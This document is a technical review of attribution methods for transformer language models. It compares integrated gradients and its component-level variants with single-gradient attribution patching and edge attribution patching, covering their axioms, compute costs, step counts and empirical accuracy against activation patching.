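# Single-pass approximations to path-based attribution in transformers, and what they preserve

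## What attribution measures, and why one gradient can mislead

Attribution divides a model's output among the things that produced it. An attribution method starts from one output value, such as the score a language model gives to the word "Paris", and gives each input token or internal component an attribution score for how much it contributed to that value. A component may be an attention head, a whole layer, a single neuron or a feature that another tool has learned to extract. Researchers use attribution scores to see which words of a prompt an answer depends on, and to find circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that carry out a behaviour.

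Many attribution methods rely on gradients, the rates at which the output changes as something inside the model changes. Path-based methods average the gradient over many points between a reference input and the real one. Single-pass methods need far less computation because they use only one backward pass, either with the true gradient or with linear approximations of the model's nonlinear parts. How much accuracy they lose depends on the transformer's nonlinear steps, so the report covers those first.

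### The forward pass of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list that can hold thousands of numbers. Each position in the text carries one such vector through the whole network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and stress that it is a running sum, because each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it.

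Each layer contains two kinds of block. One kind, the attention block, moves information between positions. Each of its heads multiplies the vector at every position by fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and softmax turns each query's scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head then outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors. The weights therefore determine which positions information comes from and the values determine what information moves, and Elhage and colleagues treat the two as separable. The heads in a block run in parallel, and their outputs are summed.

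The other block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. In current models, it is gated. It computes two lists of numbers from the same vector, passes one through a curved function called SiLU, and then multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The entries of the resulting list are the MLP's neurons.

The model also rescales the vector before every block. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. Most current language models use RMSNorm. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) explains that RMSNorm skips the subtraction and only divides by the root mean square. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) writes out the whole computation for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. The table follows its formulas, where h is the residual vector at one position, d is the number of entries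 in h, and G, U and D are fixed matrices.

| Step | Formula | Linear? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual update | h + block(RMSNorm(h)) | The addition is |
| RMSNorm | √d · h / ‖h‖ | No, because ‖h‖ changes with h |
| Queries, keys, values | fixed matrix × normalised h | Yes |
| Attention weights | Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₕ), with dₕ the head's dimension | No |
| Head output | Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, then a fixed matrix | In the values, at fixed weights |
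| Gated MLP | D (SiLU(Gh) ⊙ Uh), on normalised h, where SiLU(z) = z · σ(z) | No |
| Logits | fixed matrix × RMSNorm(h) | Yes, after the RMSNorm |

Each nonlinear step multiplies something by a factor that depends on the input. RMSNorm multiplies the vector by a factor that depends on the vector itself, attention multiplies values by input-dependent weights, SiLU multiplies z by the logistic function σ(z), and the gate multiplies one function of h by another. Holding these factors fixed makes the whole computation from embeddings to logits linear.

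### Units, baselines and patching

The last matrix produces one logit, an unbounded score, for each word in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts these scores into probabilities. Attribution work usually explains a logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure because the residual stream is a sum, so each component adds its own amount to the difference (up to the final normalisation). By their account, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. The logit difference also ignores components that raise both logits equally. Its weakness is that it can increase when a change only lowers the wrong answer's logit.

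Attribution methods also measure a contribution relative to a baseline, which is a reference input or activation. The baseline can be zero, a component's average over a dataset, or its value on a contrasting prompt, and the choice affects what the scores measure. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if the real prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the contrasting prompt asks about Joe Biden, the scores will pick out components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. Components that only represent that the answer should be a country will score zero, however much the answer depends on them.

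The most direct way to measure a contribution is to intervene. Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value from another prompt, reruns the rest of the model and records the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activations.
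2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with one component's activation restored from the clean run.

The patching effect is the logit difference in the patched run minus that in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda divide it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Corrupted activations can also be patched into the clean run. Patching in clean activations tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in corrupted ones tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two can give very different results.

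### From one gradient to an integral

Computing a gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass, with no intervention. The forward pass stores every activation. The backward pass starts at the output value and applies the chain rule in reverse order, multiplying by each step's local derivative at the stored activations. By the time it reaches the embeddings, it has computed the derivative of the output with respect to every activation in the model.

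The simplest gradient-based score is gradient times input. For an output F and an input with entries xᵢ, the score of entry i is xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this as a first-order Taylor approximation, which estimates how much the output would change if the entry went to zero. The score therefore has an implicit baseline of zero, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. For any other baseline x′, the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ replaces xᵢ. Attribution patching applies the same method inside the model. It multiplies the gradient at a component by the change in that component's activation between two prompts, which gives a linear estimate of what activation patching would measure.

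If F were linear, the estimate would be exact and the scores would sum to F(x) − F(x′), the whole difference being explained. This summing property is called completeness, or conservation in the literature on relevance propagation, a family of methods that divide the output into shares and pass them backward through the network. When F is nonlinear, a single gradient guarantees neither exactness nor completeness.

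Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, restored completeness by averaging. Their method, integrated gradients (IG), takes the gradient at every point on the straight line from baseline to input, averages it, and multiplies by the displacement:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

To prove completeness, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a fraction α of the way along the line from x′ to x.

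By the chain rule, g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)).

Integrating from 0 to 1, Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′).

The second line is the fundamental theorem of calculus. It still holds when F has kinks, as long as F is continuous and its slope jumps only on a negligible set of points.

### A function that goes flat

To show how a single gradient can mislead, Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-variable function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function equals x up to x = 1, then stays at 1. In their example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2.

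The output rises from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1, and only x changed, so x should get a score of 1. Patching gives the same score, because resetting x to 0 lowers the output by 1. But the function is flat at x = 2, so multiplying the gradient there by the displacement of 2 gives a score of 0. The gradient at the baseline is 1, which gives a score of 2. IG gives the correct score by averaging the gradient along the path. The point on the path is 2α, so the slope is 1 while α is below one half and 0 afterwards. The average slope is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the displacement of 2 gives 1.

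IG approximates the integral with a sum over finitely many points, and a coarse sum is also wrong. Five evenly spaced points on this path (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) give a score of 0.8, and twenty-five give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using completeness as a check, adding points until the scores add up to roughly the output difference.

A gradient can also overstate an input's contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a ReLU that switches on at 10. Just below 10, gradient times input gives x a score of 0. At x = 10.1, it gives x a score of 10.1 and the constant term a compensating −10, although the output is only 0.1.

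They also describe a two-input case in which patching gives misleading scores. Let y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0 for both. Either input alone brings y to its maximum of 1. Resetting one input to 0 therefore changes nothing, so each scores 0. Patching in the other direction, by raising one input from the baseline, gives each a score of 1. The scores sum to 0 or 2, although the true total is 1, whereas IG gives each input 1/2. Heimersheim and Nanda call such arrangements OR gates and find something like them in real models, where backup attention heads take over when another head fails. The takeover is usually partial (about 70 per cent in one study they cite), so patching still gives the original head a score, but a smaller one. Gradient methods are usually judged against patching, and this case is a reason to read a patching result as the answer to one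 particular causal question.

Flat regions also occur in transformers, most obviously in the softmax. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens. The weight on one of them is the logistic function of the gap between their raw scores. At a gap of 8, that weight is 0.9997 and the slope is about 0.0003. If a patched-in key changes the gap to −8, the weight drops by nearly 1, but the gradient predicts a drop of about 0.005. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found signs of this in the open model Pythia-12B. Attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys that had large effects under real patching, and in many of these cases the patch had shifted attention sharply.

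### The price of doing better

Researchers use a single gradient to save compute. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. In the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons on a 1,024-token prompt, treating a neuron at each position as separate, and a study normally averages over many prompts. Attribution patching scores all the neurons on a prompt with two forward passes and one backward pass.

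IG falls in between. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations were enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used only 10 backward passes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the compute for IG at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion or more parameters. These figures vary so widely partly because IG can be extended to internal components in several ways, some of which need a separate path for each component.

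There are four main responses to this trade-off. The first is to integrate anyway and run the extra passes. The second is to use the plain gradient, as Kramár and colleagues do to shortlist components for real patching, and correct it for curvature if necessary, as Zhang and Wang propose. The third is to freeze the nonlinear parts. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) treats attention weights and similar factors as constants in the backward pass, so the gradient comes from a replacement model with the same output at that one input. The fourth is to use secant slopes, an idea that goes back to Shrikumar and colleagues. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on both the input and the baseline, divides each operation's change in output by its change in input, and passes these ratios backward in place of derivatives.

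These approaches give different attributions for the flat function. Integration returns 1, and so does the secant slope between x = 0 and x = 2, which is 1/2, multiplied by the change in x. The plain gradient returns 0, and a curvature correction computed at x = 2 doesn't change that, because the second derivative there is also 0. Freezing returns 0 too, since a ReLU that is off at the input stays off in the replacement model. SiLU and softmax are smooth and seldom perfectly flat, so this example doesn't show which approach is best for language models. But if freezing outperforms the plain gradient in those models, the reason must be something other than fixing this kind of saturation.

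## The case for integrating along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues defended IG with axioms, properties they thought every attribution method should have, because they did not trust the available tests. A common test alters the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the output drops, but the output may drop only because the altered image is unlike any in the training data. They could not think of a test that distinguished a bad attribution method from a faulty model or from side effects of altering the data.

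### What the axioms rule out

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" starts with an axiom called sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient and freezing both break this rule on the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat for x > 1.

Implementation invariance requires identical scores for any two networks that give the same output on every input. Gradients meet this requirement because a derivative depends only on the function. Secant slopes do not, as two networks from the paper's appendix show:

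f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input. From the baseline (0, 0) to the input (3, 1), that output rises from 0 to 1, and IG scores x₁ at 1.5 and x₂ at −0.5 in both networks. Secant slopes give the same scores for f, where the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output rises by 1, a slope of 1/2. In g, the outer ReLU's input rises only from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1 and the scores are 2 and −1. Both pairs of scores sum to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the discrepancy.

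Sundararajan and colleagues say the violation occurs because the chain rule fails for secant slopes. The rule does hold in a chain with a single variable at each step, because the intermediate differences cancel. The violation arises when several inputs meet, because the division of credit then depends on where the kinks are in the network. Freezing also violates the axiom, because its gradient depends on which factor of a product the analyst treats as constant.

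Completeness, the third property, implies sensitivity because if only one feature changed, its score must equal the whole change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues want completeness wherever people use the score's numeric value, as in a model that sets insurance premiums.

A path method integrates the gradient along some route, straight or curved, from baseline to input. Two further conditions require that a variable the function ignores scores zero, and that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman, from the economics of cost sharing, for the claim that only path methods always satisfy both conditions together with implementation invariance and completeness. They then prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two interchangeable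 inputs with equal values and equal baselines.

Averages over several paths can satisfy all the same axioms as IG. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over every possible order. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley–Shubik gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Their stronger argument is the amount of computation Shapley–Shubik needs, since n inputs have n! orders and even one order takes n runs of the network.

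### Three ways to score a component

The axioms concern inputs, whereas circuit research scores heads, neurons and features. Researchers have extended IG to these components in three main ways.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed conductance. They start from the IG of each input and use the chain rule to keep only the part that flows through a component y:

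Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

Their implementation scaled so badly that they limited one experiment to 100 images. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) gives a form that needs less computation. The difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the rate at which input i changes along the path, so the sum over inputs of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂y/∂xᵢ is dy/dα, the rate at which y changes along the path. At each step, a program can then multiply the gradient of the output with respect to y by the change in y since the previous step, and add up the products.

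Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reached a similar formula from a different starting point, edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores the connection from one component to a later one. EAP multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later one's input. Their version, EAP-IG, averages that gradient over five blends of the two prompts' embeddings. Arora and colleagues call the general approach IG-inputs.

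*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) keeps the prompt fixed and interpolates the component's activation, usually in 10 steps. Arora and colleagues call this version IG-activations. The components in *Sparse Feature Circuits* are features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few active features out of thousands.

In the table, x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′) is the blended input and Δy is the component's activation at x minus its activation at x′.

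| Version | What moves | Score of component y |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | The input, and y with it | ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y at x(α) · dy/dα dα |
| IG-inputs | The input, and y with it | Δy · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y at x(α) dα |
| IG-activations | Only y, with the input fixed at x | Δy · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y with y set to y(x′) + αΔy dα |

Conductance satisfies completeness for any layer that carries all of the input's influence on the output. In a transformer, the residual stream after a given block, taken across all positions, meets this condition, but the MLP neurons of one layer do not because the residual connection bypasses them. Implementation invariance holds only in a narrower sense, since a component is itself part of the implementation. Two networks are guaranteed the same conductance values only if they share the layer's activations and the function from that layer to the output.

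IG-inputs does not satisfy completeness, because it averages the gradient first and multiplies by the total change in y afterwards. Suppose a single input x moves from 0 to 1, with y = x² and F = y². The output changes by 1. Conductance is ∫ 2α² · 2α dα = 1, but IG-inputs gives 1 · ∫ 2α² dα = 2/3. This is because y changes mostly late in the path, where the gradient is large, while IG-inputs weights all parts of the path equally. If y = √x instead, y changes mostly early and IG-inputs gives 4/3. In general, the error is the covariance along the path between the gradient and the rate at which y changes. The error is zero when that rate is constant, which is why Arora and colleagues consider IG-inputs a reasonable approximation in that case.

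IG-activations has a different guarantee. If only one neuron moves, its score equals F(x) minus the output with that neuron at its baseline value, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This is exactly the activation patching effect, which a single patched run would give with less computation. Moving many features at once saves computation, but their scores then sum to the effect of patching all of them together, and each score is a share of that joint effect. Marks and colleagues can do this only for features that do not depend on one another, so each sublayer needs its own set of steps and the total number of steps grows with the model's depth. EAP-IG scores every edge in the model from the same five passes.

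Conductance and patching can also give different results for a component that has the same activation on both prompts. Patching it changes nothing, and IG-inputs and IG-activations both give it a score of 0. Conductance can still give it a non-zero score if the component's activation rises and falls along the path while the gradient changes.

### Does integration find better components?

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP with EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, a model with 32,491 edges between components. They built circuits from the highest-scoring edges and measured faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its corrupted values. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task. The gap was widest on choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and on naming a word's category. On verb agreement, EAP's circuits with fewer than 1,000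 edges were completely unfaithful, partly because EAP undervalued the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. Marks and colleagues also found that the plain gradient underestimates effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, and that integration corrects much of the error.

EAP-IG achieves these gains without estimating patching better across all edges. Its scores had a higher linear correlation with real patching effects than EAP's did, but its ranking of all edges agreed with patching less well. It was better mainly among the top 50 or so edges. On a task where the model must work out which of two people received an object, both methods leveled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores passed 0.8.

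Integration also works with measures for which a single gradient fails. Many researchers score a patch by the KL divergence between the original and patched output distributions, which suits any task. At the clean prompt the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. EAP therefore scores every edge 0. EAP-IG avoids this by taking gradients at blended inputs where the gradient is not zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still presents EAP-IG as the remedy for a loss whose gradient is zero at the clean prompt.

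Earlier experiments with conductance were less favourable. In an image classifier, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters one at a time and found that the drop in output correlated at 0.79 with conductance but at 0.92 with gradient times activation. They argue that removing one filter is close to taking a discrete gradient, so the test favours gradients. When they trained new classifiers on the five highest-scoring filters, accuracy was 69 per cent with the filters chosen by conductance and 57 per cent with those chosen by gradient times activation. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje reset a tenth of the neurons in a digit classifier's first layer to their baseline values. The difference between the neurons' summed scores and the actual change in output was almost the same for ten-step integration as for the plain gradient, which ran about 40 times faster. They warn that this similarity may not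 hold elsewhere. In language models, Arora and colleagues got better neuron circuits from RelP's single pass than from ten-step IG-activations.

### How many steps are enough

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that when a finite sum replaces IG's integral, the gap between the total of the scores and the output difference equals the numerical error in the summed integral. Errors in individual scores can cancel, so a small gap does not show that each score is accurate.

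Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the error from approximating IG with gradients sampled along the path. In a ReLU network, the gradient along a line is constant between kinks, so they located every kink and computed IG exactly. They then applied the completeness check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend to three image classifiers. Scores that passed the check still differed from the exact values by an average of 25, 24 and 45 per cent. To get reliably within 5 per cent, they needed an average of 137 to 269 evenly spaced points, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval, reduced this to between 92 and 223. Their exact method does not work for current language models, because softmax and SiLU curve continuously.

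Published step counts for language models differ by a factor of several hundred. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried 100 to 1,500 steps for scoring input tokens and settled on 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral and 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. Circuit studies use far fewer steps. Hanna and colleagues found similar faithfulness at every setting from 3 steps to 50. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compared attributions by their similarity and found a difference of 0.06 to 0.10 with one to three steps, but 0.26 to 0.31 with four to seven.

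Hanna and colleagues suggest two reasons why a few steps are enough for finding circuits. Two similar prompts probably produce activations much closer together than an ordinary input and a zero baseline do, so the path is shorter. Choosing edges also requires only a good ranking near the top, not accurate values. A five-step score is therefore weak evidence of how much an edge contributes, even when the circuit is good. Accurate values take more compute. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) found that the completeness gap in its own path method roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled, so shrinking the gap tenfold would take about ten times the compute.

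### Shortening the path

Two methods from 2026 integrate through only part of the model. One of them, *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026), identifies the layers at which a predicted token gains its probability. It takes the residual vector after each chosen layer and applies only the final normalisation, the output matrix and the softmax. Its path runs from a baseline vector through these residual vectors in order, and each layer's score is the integral over the segment that ends at its vector. That integral equals the probability read out at this layer minus the probability read out at the previous one. The default version computes this difference directly, without gradients, so the scores sum to the total change in probability for any number of integration steps.

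To be exact in this way, IG-Lens has to leave out everything a layer contributes through later attention and MLP blocks. An early layer that retrieves a fact for a later head to use gets no credit for it unless the output matrix can already decode the answer. The scores also depend on which layers the user includes, and they do not divide a layer's credit among its heads or neurons. Nguyen proposes testing whether ablating the layers that IG-Lens identifies lowers the probability most, but has not yet done so.

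*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) integrates across one layer at a time, with separate paths through the layer's attention block and its MLP. It explains the length of the change in one token's output vector, using 32 steps. Completeness holds for each block, but it concerns how far a vector moved, not whether the movement helped the model's answer. On 1,700 sentences in BERT-base, an older 12-layer model, Suzuki and colleagues multiplied the attention and MLP shares and compared the result with IG over the whole layer. Agreement depended heavily on the attention baseline and hardly at all on the MLP baseline. The method takes a lot of compute because it needs scores for every head and output token. Suzuki and colleagues give this compute requirement as their reason for testing only BERT-base.

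### Inputs the model never sees

The straight line also passes through inputs that no text produces. The midpoint between the embeddings of "Eiffel" and "Colosseum" is not the embedding of any token, and the gradient there may reflect behaviour that training never shaped. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the all-zero embedding, when used as the baseline, is not a valid input either, but they defend it because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They raise the same worry about Shapley–Shubik, whose mixtures of input and baseline may be unlike anything in the training data.

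This objection doesn't undermine completeness, which holds however the function behaves between the endpoints. The individual shares are more vulnerable to it because they depend on the gradients along the path.

Hanna and colleagues tested an average of the gradients at only the clean and corrupted prompts, which are both real text. EAP-IG beat this two-point average only on verb agreement. Most of EAP-IG's advantage over a single gradient therefore does not depend on artificial inputs, but the result also suggests that most of the path is unnecessary. However, the two-point average is not guaranteed to give the correct score. On the flat function, the gradients at the ends of the path are 1 and 0, and their average of 1/2 gives the correct score for an input of 2. For an input of 4, the same average gives a score of 2, but the output still changes by only 1.

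Other methods do not avoid the problem entirely. Activation patching, the usual standard for comparison, mixes activations from two prompts into a state that neither prompt would produce. A single gradient is computed at a real input, but using it to predict the effect of a large change assumes that the slope stays constant over the whole change.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* replaces the straight line with a path that follows the causal relations among the features. On a dataset with 6,941 features, its median completeness gap was about 20 times that of ordinary IG, which the paper attributes to an extra derivative that the method has to estimate numerically. Only the straight line guarantees equal scores for interchangeable inputs.

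## The case for the plain gradient

A single gradient guarantees neither completeness nor sensitivity. Researchers who use it defend it as a fast way to decide which components to examine more closely. Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) introduced the method as a source of hypotheses to check with activation patching and stricter tests.

### A first-order estimate of patching

Nanda patches activations from the clean run into the corrupted run. Take one component with activation a in the clean run and a′ in the corrupted run. Let m(a) be the logit difference when the corrupted run uses the activation a at that component and computes everything after it as usual. The patching effect is m(a) − m(a′). A Taylor expansion around a′ gives

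m(a) = m(a′) + (a − a′) · ∇m(a′) + higher-order terms

Dropping the higher-order terms leaves the attribution patching score:

m(a) − m(a′) ≈ (a − a′) · ∇m(a′)

Exact patching needs a new run for every component because each patch changes everything downstream. The estimate instead uses gradients from the unpatched corrupted run, which all components share. One forward pass on the clean prompt therefore gives every a, one on the corrupted prompt gives every a′, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Each score can then be computed with a subtraction and a dot product.

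Nanda works out the saving for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. On a 100-token prompt, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, making the method about 30,000 times faster. Nanda admits the comparison is slightly unfair, since a careful researcher would patch whole heads first and split only the important ones by position.

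Scores from a linear estimate also add up within a layer. An attention block's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores from different layers don't add up, because the gradient at a head in layer 7 includes the head's effect through layer 8.

### Small components and whole residual streams

Nanda tested the estimate in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag. The estimates were close to the real patching effects for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the outputs of nearly all attention and MLP blocks. They were poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP.

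A linear estimate works best for small changes. In a transformer, a change's size should be measured relative to the residual stream, because LayerNorm rescales that stream before every block. One head's output is usually a small part of the stream, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions it is also likely to be nearly perpendicular to the rest. Patching it therefore hardly changes the stream's length, and LayerNorm behaves almost like a fixed scaling.

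Replacing the whole stream, however, can make the estimate inaccurate, even just before the output, where Nanda had expected it to be nearly perfect. Let v be the final residual vector in the corrupted run and w the one in the clean run, with equal lengths and an angle θ between them. The derivative of normalisation is zero along v, since stretching a vector doesn't alter its normalised version. The gradient therefore captures only the part of w perpendicular to v. Let m(w) and m(v) be the logit differences in the clean and corrupted runs, leaving out constant bias terms. The estimated change is m(w) − cos θ · m(v), while the true change is m(w) − m(v). If the logit difference goes from −3 to 3 and θ is 60 degrees, the true change is 6, but the gradient predicts 4.5. Treating the vector's length as a constant in the backward pass gives exactly 6 here, and Nanda suggests this form of freezing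 as a possible remedy.

Nanda's explanation for the first MLP is that GPT-2 small uses it to extend the token embedding. The vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, so there is little reason for the model to behave smoothly between two of them.

Nanda also expects better estimates near the output, where fewer nonlinear steps remain, and for moderate shifts in attention, such as a weight that goes from 0.3 to 0.7. The estimate is poor when a weight goes from near 0 to near 1. Some failures don't favor exact patching, because it fails too. If a head acts only when its query and key both carry the right information, and the two prompts differ in both, patching either one alone may do nothing. Nanda argues that attribution patching mostly breaks in situations like this. Saturated attention is an important exception, because exact patching detects the change and the gradient does not.

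### From components to edges

A circuit also includes the connections between components, and there are far more connections than components. Nanda sketched a way to score them all from the same three passes, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned the idea into a search algorithm, edge attribution patching (EAP). They patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, so the gradient comes from the clean run. For an edge from component u to component v, with L as the output measure, the score is

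(u's output on the corrupted prompt − u's output on the clean prompt) · ∂L/∂(v's input)

One backward pass is enough because v reads from the residual stream, which is the sum of everything earlier components have written to it. Changing any term of that sum by a given amount changes the sum by the same amount, so the gradient with respect to v's input can be used to score every edge that ends at v. The algorithm averages the absolute score of each edge over many prompt pairs and keeps the k edges with the highest averages.

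Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), an earlier algorithm that starts from the full network and prunes edges that activation patching shows to be unimportant. Each of ACDC's measurements takes another forward pass. They used three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand: IOI, choosing a later year, and completing the documentation of a Python function. For each method, they plotted the share of the known circuit's edges it recovered against the share of other edges it wrongly included, at every cutoff. EAP had the largest area under this curve on two of the three tasks, and ACDC had the largest on the third when it used KL divergence as its measure. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-built circuits are an imperfect standard, since the people who built them may have missed edges.

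EAP's success is surprising because its scores only approximate the effects that ACDC measures directly. Syed and colleagues checked the approximation on the Python task, where the model was small enough to patch every edge. The scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in real patching effects (R² = 0.27). In the linear fit, a score of 1 corresponded to a real effect of about 0.5 on average (slope 0.531), and they conclude that EAP makes effects look twice as large as they are.

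The slope of 0.531 and R² of 0.27 suggest that the errors come more from scatter than from scores being uniformly twice the real effects. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation is √0.27, or 0.52, and dividing 0.531 by 0.52 gives a ratio of about 1.02, so the real effects are about as spread out as the scores. Halving every score would leave most of the error, because the scores are too high for some edges and too low for others.

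Some of the worst errors were overestimates. Syed and colleagues took one overestimated edge and gradually moved its activation from the clean to the corrupted value. The logit difference rose and then flattened, so the initial slope predicted too large a change. Other outliers with the same curve all began at the embeddings. Syed and colleagues suspect that the model reacts oddly to blends of two embeddings.

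### Good rankings from poor estimates

Building a circuit requires only the order of the scores. Suppose four edges have true effects of 4, 2, 0.1 and 0.05, and the gradient estimates them at 9, 3, 0.4 and 0.2. Every estimate is at least 50 per cent too high, but the order is correct. When a few effects are large and the rest are close to zero, even a big relative error rarely moves an unimportant edge to the top of the ranking.

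Later measurements also show that attribution patching can misestimate the size of effects and still find the most important components. Zhang and Wang compared it with real patching on 14 model-task pairs. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the full range of effects. On IOI in GPT-2 small the error was 18 per cent, yet attribution patching still found 95 per cent of the 20 heads that ranked highest under real patching.

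The mistakes matter most for components near the cutoff. One head in that circuit detects repeated names, and attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 7th under real patching but 27th by gradient, so a circuit of 20 heads chosen by gradient would leave it out. The ranking is also less reliable in some models. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B.

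### Components the gradient misses

Kramár and colleagues evaluated attribution patching for the use Nanda had proposed. They ranked components by gradient, patched them one at a time from the top, and counted the forward passes needed to find the K components with the largest true effects. A false positive adds only one patch to this procedure, but a false negative can add many, because finding it means patching far down the list.

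In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the plain gradient needed fewer passes than any alternative outside the attribution patching family. These alternatives included patching in random order, patching random subsets and comparing averages, and patching blocks of components before splitting them. The gradient did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text, so it did not require carefully matched prompts. Kramár and colleagues measured only how well the method ranked components, not whether its scores matched the sizes of the effects.

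The plain gradient can produce two kinds of false negative. One comes from saturated attention. For queries and keys, this can be fixed by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only from the attention weights onward. The other comes from effects that cancel. A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. Suppose its direct effect is 1 and its indirect effect is −0.9, so its true total is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a ninth, it gives −1, and the total score is 0, which hides the component completely.

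Kramár and colleagues address cancellation with a method called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass with a different layer blocked each time:

1. Run the two prompts and store the activations, as in ordinary attribution patching.
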